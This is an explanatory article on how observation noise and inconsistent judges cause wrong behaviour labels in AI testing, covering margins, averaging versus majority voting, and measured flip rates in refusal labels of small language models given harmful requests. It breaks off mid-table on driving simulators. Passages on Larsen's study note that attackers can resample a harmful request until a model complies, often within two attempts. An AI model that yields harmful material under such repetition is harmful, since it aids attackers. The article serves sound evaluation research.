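# Observation noise and wrong behaviour labels in AI testing, and how surrogate models filter the noise

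## Behaviour labels and the sources of noise in a test

Testers of AI systems run a system under chosen conditions and record what it does. The raw record may be a page of text, a log of positions or a video of a robot arm. Such records are too detailed to count or compare, so testers sort each run into a category, called a behaviour label. A chatbot's reply to a dangerous request might be labelled "refused" or "complied", and a simulated drive "safe", "near miss" or "collision". Failure rates, many benchmark scores and catalogues of known failure modes all depend on these labels.

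Many systems give different results when testers repeat the same test. A single run can therefore put the system in the wrong category, and a long series of runs can fill a catalogue with behaviours that the system does not have. Engineers who work with noisy simulations fit a statistical model to all the runs together and read the category from the model's estimate instead of from any single run. This method treats variation as error, but sometimes testers should report the variation itself.

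### From a run to a label

Take a simulated car that approaches a pedestrian crossing. The tester fixes the car's speed, the pedestrian's starting point and the light. Together these conditions make up the test input, written x. The run yields a number, say the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. Suppose this distance would be 1.2 metres if nothing random disturbed the run. That value is the latent outcome, f(x), "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The tester sees an observation y, which differs from f(x) by the observation noise η (the Greek letter eta):

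y = f(x) + η

A labelling rule, φ (phi), turns an outcome into a behaviour label. In this example, the rule might label any distance below 1 metre a near miss and any other distance safe. If the noise in one run is −0.3 metres, the tester observes 0.9 metres and records a near miss, although the latent outcome is safe. The label from one run, φ(y), is called the single-run label.

The notation follows Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024), in *BEACON*, a method for finding as many different behaviours of an expensive system as a limited budget allows, with chemistry and materials science as its main applications. Their outcomes can be lists of several numbers, and their φ divides the space of possible outcomes into regions and returns the index of the region where an outcome falls. They put the central problem in one line. It may happen that

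φ(f(x) + η) ≠ φ(f(x)),

and the result is what they call "spurious behavior assignments".

Tang and colleagues assume that η follows a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which small deviations are more common than large ones and positive and negative deviations are equally likely. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation, σ, of the centre, and about 95% fall within two. With σ = 0.2 metres, the car at the crossing would produce distances between 0.8 and 1.6 metres in about 95 of 100 runs, and some of those distances would fall below the 1-metre line. Because the noise has a mean of zero, the average of many runs approaches f(x).

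Testers usually run a system on many inputs to find out how it behaves, and the series of runs they make under one budget is called an evaluation campaign. When each run takes a lot of time or money, they often add a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that is quick to run. It learns from the runs already made and predicts the outcome at any other input, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Pires, Moustapha and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning*, divide surrogates into two classes. An interpolating surrogate passes exactly through every observation, so it reproduces the noise along with the outcome. A regression surrogate can smooth out the noise because it only has to pass near the observations.

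Work on autonomous vehicles had already used surrogates to map behaviour. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, simulated an undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal and then a recovery point before its battery ran out. The test input was the positions of three obstacles. They used a surrogate to choose inputs near which a small change altered the result a lot, then clustered the runs into "performance modes" and located the boundaries between them. Debroux (2018), in *Use of Modal Analysis and Surrogate Solution Surfaces*, proposed a similar method for autonomous systems in general, in which modes appear as zones on the surrogate's surface and steep slopes mark the transitions. Debroux demonstrated it on a noise-free mathematical function of two variables. With noise, two neighbouring runs can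 differ sharply even where there is no boundary.

### Where the randomness comes from

Variation can come from the system under test, the environment in which the test runs, or the grader who assigns the label. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied how to cut a failing test down to the part that causes the failure. They chose three systems that are random for different reasons.

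One system is an elevator dispatcher from the manufacturer Orona, a program that decides which elevator answers each call. The test input describes the building's elevators and lists the passengers, who can number in the thousands for a full day. A commercial simulator runs through the day and writes the waiting times and energy use to a file. A checking program, called a test oracle, then reads the file and returns pass or fail. The simulator is deterministic, but the dispatcher uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from random candidate solutions and improves them by random mutation and recombination. The same passengers can therefore get different elevators on a second run.

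The Leo Rover is a small wheeled robot with a neural network that turns camera images into speed and steering commands. A test input consists of a starting point and a circuit, and the robot fails the test if it leaves the lines. Most of the randomness in these tests comes from outside the neural network. The Gazebo simulator's physics engine and event timing vary slightly between runs. Image processing takes longer when the computer is busy, so the network may receive a different frame. Messages between the robot's components arrive with random delays. A small difference in steering changes the next image, which changes the next command.

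The third system is a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state into movements. A test input is an instruction and an initial arrangement of objects, and a run passes if the robot completes the task within a set time. The model produces each movement by drawing random numbers from a normal distribution and transforming them into actions, so with the same scene and instruction, the gripper may close firmly on an object in one run and miss it in the next.

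Language models vary for similar reasons. A model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should remove the randomness, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial interfaces still return varying answers. One cause is rounding in the model's arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding changes with the number of requests a computer processes together and with the number and version of its graphics chips. A rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. The effect varies widely between models. In *The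 Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent harmful requests to small open models five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses for 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

When an agent writes and runs programs, even more of the environment can affect the test result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that strict memory limits shut down some tasks after a momentary spike in memory use. Infrastructure errors like these affected 5.8% of tasks under strict limits and 0.5% with no limit.

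The grader can be a separate source of noise. Valle and colleagues' oracles are fixed programs, but a person or another language model usually labels free text, which makes φ itself inconsistent. Larsen used a judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to sort every response into refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and isolated the judge's inconsistency by looking at prompts whose five responses were byte-identical. Any disagreement among those five labels had to come from the judge. The labels disagreed for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen.

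Those rates are low, but the task was easy. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific research problems, had two much stronger judges each grade the same 52 AI-written submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%, although Opus was more consistent on individual rubric items. A submission passes a stage only if every relevant item passes, so a change on one item can change the overall grade. The amount of grader noise in the label therefore depends on how the labelling rule combines the item grades.

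Repeated grading by one judge measures only how much that judge's verdicts vary. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) distinguishes this variation from systematic bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, and from disagreement between judge models. In its experiments, judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time and with one another 76% of the time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Judges that differ consistently are in effect applying different labelling rules, and rerunning them cannot show which rule is right.

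"Noise" can also mean the chance variation in which questions end up in a benchmark. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. Data noise affects how far a score generalises to other questions, but it cannot cause a run to be mislabelled, so it is not part of η.

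### Measurement error or behaviour

Calling φ(f(x)) the true label assumes that each test input has one right outcome, which the noise obscures. This assumption is reasonable for some tests. In others, an input has no single right outcome, and the truth about it is a behaviour rate, the share of runs in which a given behaviour occurs.

Two papers by the same four engineers at ETH Zürich show that whether counting failures among a model's outputs gives the right failure probability depends on whether the randomness is observation error or part of the model. Both concern the probability that a structure or machine fails, where failure means that some function of its condition drops to zero or below. In their work on noisy models, Pires and colleagues start from a noise-free function g(x) that they can observe only with an added error ε. They want the probability that g(X) ≤ 0, where the capital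 X stands for inputs that vary at random. Counting failures among the noisy outputs instead gives the probability that g(X) + ε ≤ 0, which they treat as an error to correct. *Reliability analysis of non-deterministic models using stochastic emulators* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) covers simulators that are themselves random. Here the engineers want the probability of failure with all the randomness included, and counting failures among the raw outputs estimates it correctly. Both papers use wind turbines as an example.

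For random simulators, Pires and colleagues define a behaviour rate s(x), the probability of failure at a fixed input x. s(x) must be 0 or 1 if the input has one true outcome, but can take any value from 0 to 1 if the system is random. The overall probability of failure is the average of s(x) over the inputs the system will receive.

A tester cannot work out from the data alone which description fits, but can ask whether the randomness will still be there when the system is in use. Orona's genetic algorithm would also make random choices in a real building, and GR00T would also draw random numbers in a real kitchen. If the arm drops a cup in three runs out of ten, the useful finding is a drop rate of about 0.3, and the three drops are not measurement errors. Gazebo's quirks of event timing exist only in the simulator, so a tester who cares about the physical Leo Rover wants the outcome without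 them. But the physical rover has processing delays and late messages too, so the scatter in its simulated results is part error and part behaviour.

With language models, testers usually want to measure the rate of a behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces a target behaviour. They do so because a model can look safe in a small test and still fail once it handles billions of requests. A prompt that draws out dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts will be labelled "refused" after almost any single run, and by a majority vote over any reasonable number of runs, but it would still produce about a hundred failures in a million attempts.

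Larsen reports such a rate for each prompt, as the share of 20 responses that the judge labelled as compliance. One request for copyrighted content drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. The most common label, "partial", is a sensible reference for checking whether a single run is typical, but as a description of the risk it omits the 7 full answers. An attacker can repeat a request until it succeeds. Among the prompts that produced any compliance, Larsen's median expected number of attempts before the first success was two.

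Any random behaviour can be written as f(x) + η. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) does this for simulators in general, writing each output as an expected value plus a variable part. But applying φ to the expected value can give the wrong label. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left in half its runs and on the right in the other half, its average path goes straight through the obstacle. φ would then return "collision" for a robot that never collides.

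Measurement error need not average out to zero. A memory limit that shuts down a program can turn a success into a failure but hardly ever the reverse, so repeated runs converge on a score that is too low. However, not all of the effect is error. When Anthropic raised the limit beyond about three times the recommended memory, success rates rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the agent use methods that had been impossible before. At that point the memory limit is a test condition, so it belongs in x, where the tester fixes and reports it, rather than in η.

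Both kinds of variation often occur in the same test. A chatbot's replies to a prompt differ from run to run, which is part of its behaviour, and the judge mislabels a few of them, which is error. To find how often the replies comply, the tester has to remove the judge's errors and keep the chatbot's own variation. A method that smooths all variation alike will not do this.

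## How one noisy observation gets the wrong label

When the variation between runs is measurement error, each test input has one right label, φ(f(x)), but a single run may return a different one. How often a run returns the right label depends on the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and the margin, d, which is the distance between the latent outcome and the nearest boundary between two labels.

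### One threshold

In the same example of the car at the crossing, suppose the pedestrian starts slightly closer to the road, so that the latent gap is 1.10 metres instead of 1.20. A near miss is still any gap under 1.00 metres, and σ is still 0.20 metres. The right label is "safe", by a margin of 0.10 metres.

A run returns the wrong label when the noise pulls the observed gap below 1.00 metres, which happens when η is less than −0.10. Dividing by σ puts this in standard units: η/σ has to be less than −0.5. For normal noise, the probability that η/σ falls below some value z is Φ(z), the standard normal distribution function. (The capital Φ has nothing to do with the labelling rule φ.) So

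P(wrong label) = Φ(−d/σ),

and here Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. If the tester ran this one scenario 100 times, about 31 runs would report a near miss.

| Latent gap | Margin d | Chance that one run gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0 | 50% |
| 1.10 m | 0.5σ | 31% |
| 1.20 m | 1σ | 16% |
| 1.40 m | 2σ | 2.3% |
| 1.60 m | 3σ | 0.1% |

The chance of a wrong label falls quickly as the margin grows. Doubling the margin from 1σ to 2σ cuts it by a factor of seven, as would halving the noise. With a single threshold, it cannot exceed 50% if the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, but with bias it can. If the simulator also reported every gap 0.15 metres too short, the observations for this scenario would centre on 0.95 metres and about 60% of runs would return "near miss".

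Noise of this size can be almost invisible in an average score. If a tester runs 400 scenarios once each and reports the mean gap, the errors largely cancel, and the noise left in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.20/√400, or 1 centimetre. More scenarios would make the mean steadier still, but they would not make any one scenario's label more reliable, because that label depends on the noise in a single run. A scenario with a margin of 0.10 metres has a 31% chance of the wrong label whether the tester runs four scenarios or 400. If the gaps in the suite run from 0 to 20 metres, σ is 1% of the range. A tester might reasonably ignore noise that small when comparing averages, but a label is reliable only when σ is small compared with the scenario's margin.

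Medical statisticians have long complained about thresholds, partly for this reason. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that a cutpoint makes people just on either side of it look very different even though they are very similar. In the driving test, latent gaps of 0.99 and 1.01 metres differ by only a tenth of σ, but under the labelling rule the first is a "near miss" and the second is "safe".

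### Working back from a reading

The formula starts from the latent gap, but the tester has only a reading, say 0.90 metres, and needs to know how far to trust its label. JCGM (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology on deciding whether a measured item meets its specification, gives a method for calculating this from the reading. If the tester knew very little about the gap beforehand and the noise is normal, the same formula applies, with the distance from the reading to the threshold in place of the margin. A reading of 0.90 metres therefore leaves a 31% chance that the latent gap is 1.00 metres or more. A reading exactly at the threshold leaves a 50% chance of error whichever label the tester picks.

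One remedy is a guard band, a range of values next to the threshold in which a reading does not count as proof. The guide gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should write a ticket only if the measured speed is about 107 km/h or more. With a guard band two standard deviations wide, the chance of wrongly passing an item is at most 2.3%.

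A tester could do the same at the crossing by recording "near miss" below 0.60 metres, "safe" above 1.40 metres and "undecided" in between. This makes wrong labels rare, but for the scenario with the 1.10-metre gap, 93% of runs would be labelled "undecided". The guard band reflects how little a tester can learn from one run, but it cannot add information.

Noise matters more when more outcomes lie near a boundary. According to JCGM's guide, a factory process that rarely produces items close to the limit leaves few chances for a wrong decision. Tests of autonomous systems, however, can produce many outcomes near a boundary. Mullins and colleagues, for example, steered their undersea-vehicle tests towards boundaries.

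### Categories with two edges

Many labels have a boundary on both sides. If the latent outcome lies d₁ from one edge of its category and d₂ from the other, noise can carry the observation out either way, and the two chances add up:

P(wrong label) = Φ(−d₁/σ) + Φ(−d₂/σ).

Suppose the tester sorts gaps into bands 0.40 metres wide, which is 2σ. An outcome exactly in the middle of a band is 1σ from each edge, so the chance of a wrong label is 16% + 16%, or 32%. The chance is higher everywhere else in the band, and slightly above 50% at an edge.

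To get the average error, assume that the latent outcomes are spread evenly over the band. Near a single edge, the chance of crossing it starts at 50% and dies away within a few σ. Adding up that chance over all distances from the edge gives

∫₀^∞ Φ(−t/σ) dt = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

A band's two edges together contribute 0.8σ, so the average error over a band of width w is about 0.8σ/w. This approximation is good for any band at least 2σ wide.

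| Width of the category | Error at the centre | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 62% | 63% |
| 2σ | 32% | 39% |
| 4σ | 4.6% | 20% |
| 10σ | below 0.001% | 8% |

In the table, the error rate at the centre falls much faster than the average error rate as the categories widen. In a category 10σ wide, noise almost never changes the label of an outcome at the centre, yet one label in twelve is still wrong on average, because some outcomes always lie near an edge. Halving the width of wide categories doubles the average error, since it doubles the number of edges over the same range of outcomes.

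Metrologists' standard measure for this is the width of the permitted interval divided by four times the measurement uncertainty, σ. At a value of 1 (an interval 4σ wide), a reading has to fall in about the central tenth of the interval before an inspector can be 95% confident that the item conforms. JCGM's guide describes a rule for checking measuring instruments that requires a value of at least 3, an interval 12σ wide. Even then, items spread evenly over the interval would get the wrong verdict nearly 7% of the time. Most instruments inspected probably sit well inside their limits, so the rate should be lower for them. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a catalogue of behaviours, because its cells usually cover the whole range of outcomes, including those on either side of every edge.

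Wrong labels become more likely as the outcome gains dimensions. When an outcome is a list of numbers, Tang and colleagues assume that the noise in each number is independent. On a uniform grid, an observation is in the right cell only if every coordinate is within that cell's range. If each coordinate falls outside its range with probability e, the probability of a wrong cell over m coordinates is 1 − (1 − e)^m. With cells 10σ wide, e is 8%, so the error is 15% for two coordinates, 22% for three and 56% for ten. For example, describing a drive by its smallest gap, top speed and hardest braking gives nearly three times the error of a single measurement.

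Robotics researchers meet this problem in quality-diversity search, which looks for many different ways of doing a task and keeps the best controller found for each cell of a behaviour grid. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) includes sensor noise, differing starting conditions and looseness in the robot's joints among the sources of variation. In that paper, a controller belongs to the cell that contains its expected behaviour, much as φ(f(x)) defines the right label here. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) calls solutions "lucky" when they got their place in the grid through an unrepresentative run.

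Coarse categories also have a drawback, because they discard information. Altman and Royston note that four or five groups can preserve most of the information in a measurement, whereas two groups lose a lot of it. Finer cells keep more of the original number but make each label less reliable, and whether that is a good trade depends on how the tester uses the labels. Landing in the neighbouring cell is a small error if the cells are just a rounded version of the gap, but a complete error if each cell counts as a separate behaviour.

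### Averaging repeats or voting on them

The obvious response to noise is to run the test again. With three runs of the same scenario, a tester can label the average of the three measurements, or label each run and take the majority label. The two methods give different error rates at the crossing.

Averaging n independent runs reduces the standard deviation of the noise from σ to σ/√n, so the error becomes

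Φ(−√n · d/σ).

For three runs at the crossing this is Φ(−0.87), or 19%. A majority vote is wrong when more than half the runs are wrong. Write p for the single-run error, Φ(−d/σ), and let n be odd. The error of the vote is then

Σ C(n,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With p = 0.31 and three runs the result is 23%.

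| Runs | Error after averaging | Error after voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 13% | 17% |
| 11 | 5% | 9% |
| 17 | 2% | 5% |

Averaging the gaps can give the right label when a majority vote gives the wrong one, because labelling each run separately discards how far its gap was from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 metre and three runs give gaps of 0.97, 0.98 and 1.25 metres. The first two runs are labelled "near miss", so the vote returns "near miss". But their gaps fell below the threshold by only 2 or 3 centimetres, while the third exceeded it by 25. The average takes these distances into account and, at 1.07 metres, gives the right label.

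For a single threshold, voting gives the same label as the median, the middle measurement, because more than half the runs lie below 1.00 metres exactly when the median does. Comparing voting with averaging therefore means comparing a median with a mean. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) shows that, when noise is normal, estimating a mean from one yes-or-no answer per measurement takes π/2, or about 1.57, times as many measurements as using their full values, even with well-placed thresholds. The table shows nearly the same ratio, since a vote needs 17 runs to get down to the 5% that averaging reaches with 11. Altman and Royston report a similar figure from medicine, where splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data.

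Yes-or-no labels lose more information when the threshold is far from the mean outcome. Kipnis and Duchi calculate that with a fixed threshold 2σ away from the mean, the labels carry less than 15% of the information in the measurements. The label is easy to get right at that distance, because nearly every run gives the same one. But a tester who keeps only the labels would need more than six times as many runs to estimate the margin between the mean and the threshold as precisely as the measurements allow.

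There is some evidence from language-model judges that the discarded detail is useful in practice. A judge that scores a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score, and most testers keep only the most probable one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this against taking the probability-weighted average. The judges compared pairs of responses for which the human preference was known, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across judges, prompts and datasets. Much of the gain came from ties. With GPT-4o as the judge, the most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs in one test, and the right response had the higher average in 72% of those pairs.

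A single wild measurement can make averaging give the wrong label. If a logging fault turns one of three readings into 0.40 metres and the others are 1.10 and 1.15, the mean is 0.88 and the label is "near miss", whereas a majority vote still gives "safe". The average is also meaningless for the robot that passes its obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other.

Voting also fails in a less obvious way when a narrow category lies between two wide ones. Suppose "near miss" covers only gaps from 0.85 to 1.00 metres, with "dangerous" below and "safe" above, and the latent gap is 0.925 metres, the middle of that band. With σ at 0.20 metres, 29% of runs land in the band and 35% on each side, so the right label is the least common of the three. More votes make it less likely to win, while the average of many runs settles at 0.925 metres and gives the right label. A category between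 two open-ended neighbours can never be the most common label if it is narrower than about 0.86σ, wherever in it the outcome lies. Cells of equal width do not have this problem.

Both methods require repeated runs at a single input. Pires and colleagues rule out repeating every input because the number of runs becomes unmanageable when failures are rare. They instead use a surrogate model to draw on runs at other inputs.

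### Labels with no score behind them

So far each label has come from a number, and the number has provided a margin. Often there is none. A judge may simply return "refused", "partial" or "complied", and all that repeated runs yield is how often each category occurs. If the categories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the natural reference is the most probable one, and a single run misses it with probability

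1 − max p.

For Larsen's copyright request, 11 of the 20 answers were partial. If the observed shares are the true probabilities, a single run misses the majority label 45% of the time, and a vote over three runs, with ties broken at random, still misses it 39% of the time.

The margin in this setting is the gap in probability between the two leading categories, usually written Δ. When it is small, repeats help very slowly. For two categories the binomial formula for voting applies again, with p now the probability of the less common label:

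| Probability of the more common label | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% | 16% |

In the bottom row, five runs lower the error by only four percentage points. It takes about 270 runs to bring it down to 5%, and with a split of 51 to 49 it takes about 6,800. The number grows with 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples the work. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that this is unavoidable in the worst case: with fewer than about 1/Δ² samples, a vote can keep failing at a rate that does not shrink with Δ. On the other side, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for any number of categories, A. A vote over K independent answers misses the most frequent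 one with probability at most

(A − 1) · e^(−KΔ²/2).

This bound is conservative. For a 55–45 split, it gives about 600 runs to guarantee an error of at most 5%, more than twice the number the exact calculation gives.

Testers do not know Δ beforehand, so they cannot look up the right number of runs. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, note that no number fixed in advance is enough, because the two leading probabilities may be arbitrarily close. They propose instead to check after every run whether the leader is far enough ahead. Only the two highest counts matter. If the leader has a runs and the top two have n between them, the tester stops once

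(n + 1) · C(n,a) / 2^n ≤ δ/(A − 1),

where δ is the tolerated chance of naming the wrong category. For two categories and a δ of 5%, eight runs are enough if they all agree, and twelve if one of them dissents. Larsen's copyright request is nowhere near settled by this standard. With three categories the left-hand side has to fall to 0.025, and 11 partial answers against 7 full ones give 2.3.

A firmly established majority label can still be wrong if the right answer is defined by something else, such as human graders' decisions about whether a response meets a requirement. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" because it strengthens whichever answer is most frequent, right or wrong. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested repeated voting with judge models in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*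 They had people decide whether research reports and coding agents' logs each met a specific requirement, and asked the judges the same question repeatedly. Voting improved the judges' accuracy, but most of the gain came within three to five votes, and accuracy barely changed after that. By then, voting had removed most of the random variation, leaving the mistakes that a judge makes consistently. If a judge gets a requirement right only 40% of the time, a single verdict is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote over five verdicts is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote over eleven is wrong 75% of the time.

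## How often labels change when a test is repeated

The formulas for wrong labels need a noise level and a margin. Testers rarely know either in advance, but they can repeat each test and count how often its label changes. Researchers have done this for language models given harmful requests and for simulated cars and robots. The share of tests that gave more than one label ranged from zero to about three quarters.

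### Refusal labels in language models

In a study first posted in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and asked for the harmful material directly, without the tricks attackers use to get past safety training. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Claude 3.5 Haiku then sorted the 70,080 responses into refusal, partial compliance and compliance.

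For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label. Larsen calls this share the flip rate. If the majority label of the 20 is taken as correct, a single run's label was wrong much less often.

| Model | Label changed within 20 runs | Single runs that differ from the majority label | Label changed within 5 runs at temperature 0 | Label changed within 5 runs at temperature 1 |
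|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 6.2% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The flip rate is higher because a single odd response in 20 is enough for a request to count as flipped, so the rate rises with the number of runs. If a request has a 2% chance of an unusual label on each run, the chance of at least one is about 10% in five runs and 33% in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

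Higher temperatures made the labels less stable. The four models' average flip rate within five runs rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Llama's rate rose almost fivefold, while Qwen 3's stayed at about 18% from temperature 0.3 upwards.

Most requests drew the same label all 20 times. In every model, requests that drew more compliance also had less stable labels. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. A plausible reason is that models learn a clear rule about self-harm from safety training and a vague one about copyright, which would leave many copyright requests close to the boundary between compliance and refusal. The exact percentages are doubtful, because Larsen assigned the topics afterwards by matching keywords,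 and the figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply a combined 132 unstable requests, more than the total reported for any of the four models.

The flip rate also depends on the labelling rule. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average fell from 24.9% to 17.8% with partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% with partial answers counted as refusals.

### How many repeats were enough

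To see how many runs a tester needs, Larsen drew random subsets of the runs for Llama 3.1 8B and compared each subset's majority label with that of the full set. The judge for this analysis was a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Its labels varied somewhat more than Claude's, so a single run matched the full set's majority label 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% using Claude's labels.

| Runs used | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
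|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% (all runs) | 100% (all runs) | 100% (all runs) | 100% (all runs) |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% (all runs) | | | | |

At temperature 0, one run was nearly always enough. At temperature 1, nearly one label in ten differed from the majority, and using three runs cut that to one in twenty. Further repeats helped more slowly. In the pooled column, going from three runs to ten only halved the remaining disagreement, as the voting formulas predict when labels for the requests still in dispute are split close to evenly.

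Larsen calls the majority label of the full set "ground truth", but the subsets checked against it come from the same runs that decide it, which inflates agreement. Suppose a model refuses a request half the time and partly complies the other half. A fresh run would match any fixed label 50% of the time. But a run drawn from a set of 20 matches the majority of that set 59% of the time on average, and one drawn from a set of five matches 69% of the time. The majority of three runs drawn from five matches 81% of the time. The bias disappears for requests that always get the same label, so it probably changes the overall percentages by only a few points. It inflates the single-temperature columns most, because they use only five runs. A fairer check would compare each run with the majority of a separate set.

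The pooled column mixes four temperatures, but a deployed model normally runs at one, so the column for that temperature is the better guide.

These figures don't measure the risk of a harmful answer. Larsen estimates that 69% of the 454 model-request pairs with at least one fully compliant response would produce one within five attempts.

The percentages may not carry over to other systems. All four models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and harmful requests written to get round safety training could give different results from direct ones. The study also has a single author and no human labels to show which judge was right.

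### The judge's share of the changes

Some label changes came from the judge, Claude, rather than the tested model. Claude gave inconsistent labels to byte-identical responses for 9 of the 81 requests to Qwen 2.5 whose label changed at temperature 0. The judge's true share is probably higher, because Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 154 requests. If Claude were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes, but only one or two of Llama's 45. This is a rough guess, because requests with identical responses may not be typical.

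The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent. The Llama judge ran at temperature 0, but 32% of the requests to Llama 3.1 8B still changed label under it, compared with 27.3% under Claude. Randomness in the judge therefore cannot explain most of the label changes for Llama 3.1 8B.

Larsen also had both judges label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5.

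| | Claude: refusal | Claude: partial | Claude: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama judge: refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 |
| Llama judge: partial | 197 | 1,842 | 558 |
| Llama judge: compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 |

The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses, mostly because refusals are so common. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both judges gave that label to only 41%.

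If the judges applied the same standard and differed only by chance, each pair of opposite cells in the table would be about equal. That holds for partial answers against compliance, with 558 disagreements one way and 532 the other, but not for refusals. Claude marked 1,580 responses as partial that the Llama judge marked as refusals, and the reverse happened 197 times. Claude also marked 940 responses as fully compliant that the Llama judge marked as refusals, and the reverse happened 6 times. Claude evidently applies a stricter definition of refusal, and it labelled 49% more responses as compliant than the Llama judge did. Neither repetition nor a statistical model fitted to one judge's labels would remove this bias.

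When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter removes real variation in the model as well as judge noise, because judges tend to disagree about borderline responses, and a model that behaves inconsistently produces more of those.

### Simulated driving

In software engineering, a test is flaky if its result changes when nobody has changed the test or the program. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured flakiness in five test set-ups built on two widely used driving simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. Their definitions separate the noise in a measurement from its effect on the verdict. If n runs of one test give the scores f₁ to fₙ, the test's soft flakiness is

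max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ).

A test is hard flaky if repeated runs give at least one score above the pass threshold and at least one at or below it, so that its label changes. Soft flakiness measures how widely the scores spread.

In four of the set-ups, a car drove through a junction in a small town with other vehicles. Amini and colleagues scored each run on whether the car kept to its lane, how close it came to other vehicles and to fixed objects, and whether it reached its destination. In the last set-up, the car drove on an empty single-lane road, and they scored only lane keeping. They generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up, but only 100 for the slow Transfuser system, and they ran every test ten times. The table gives the share of tests that were hard flaky.

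| Set-up | Lane keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
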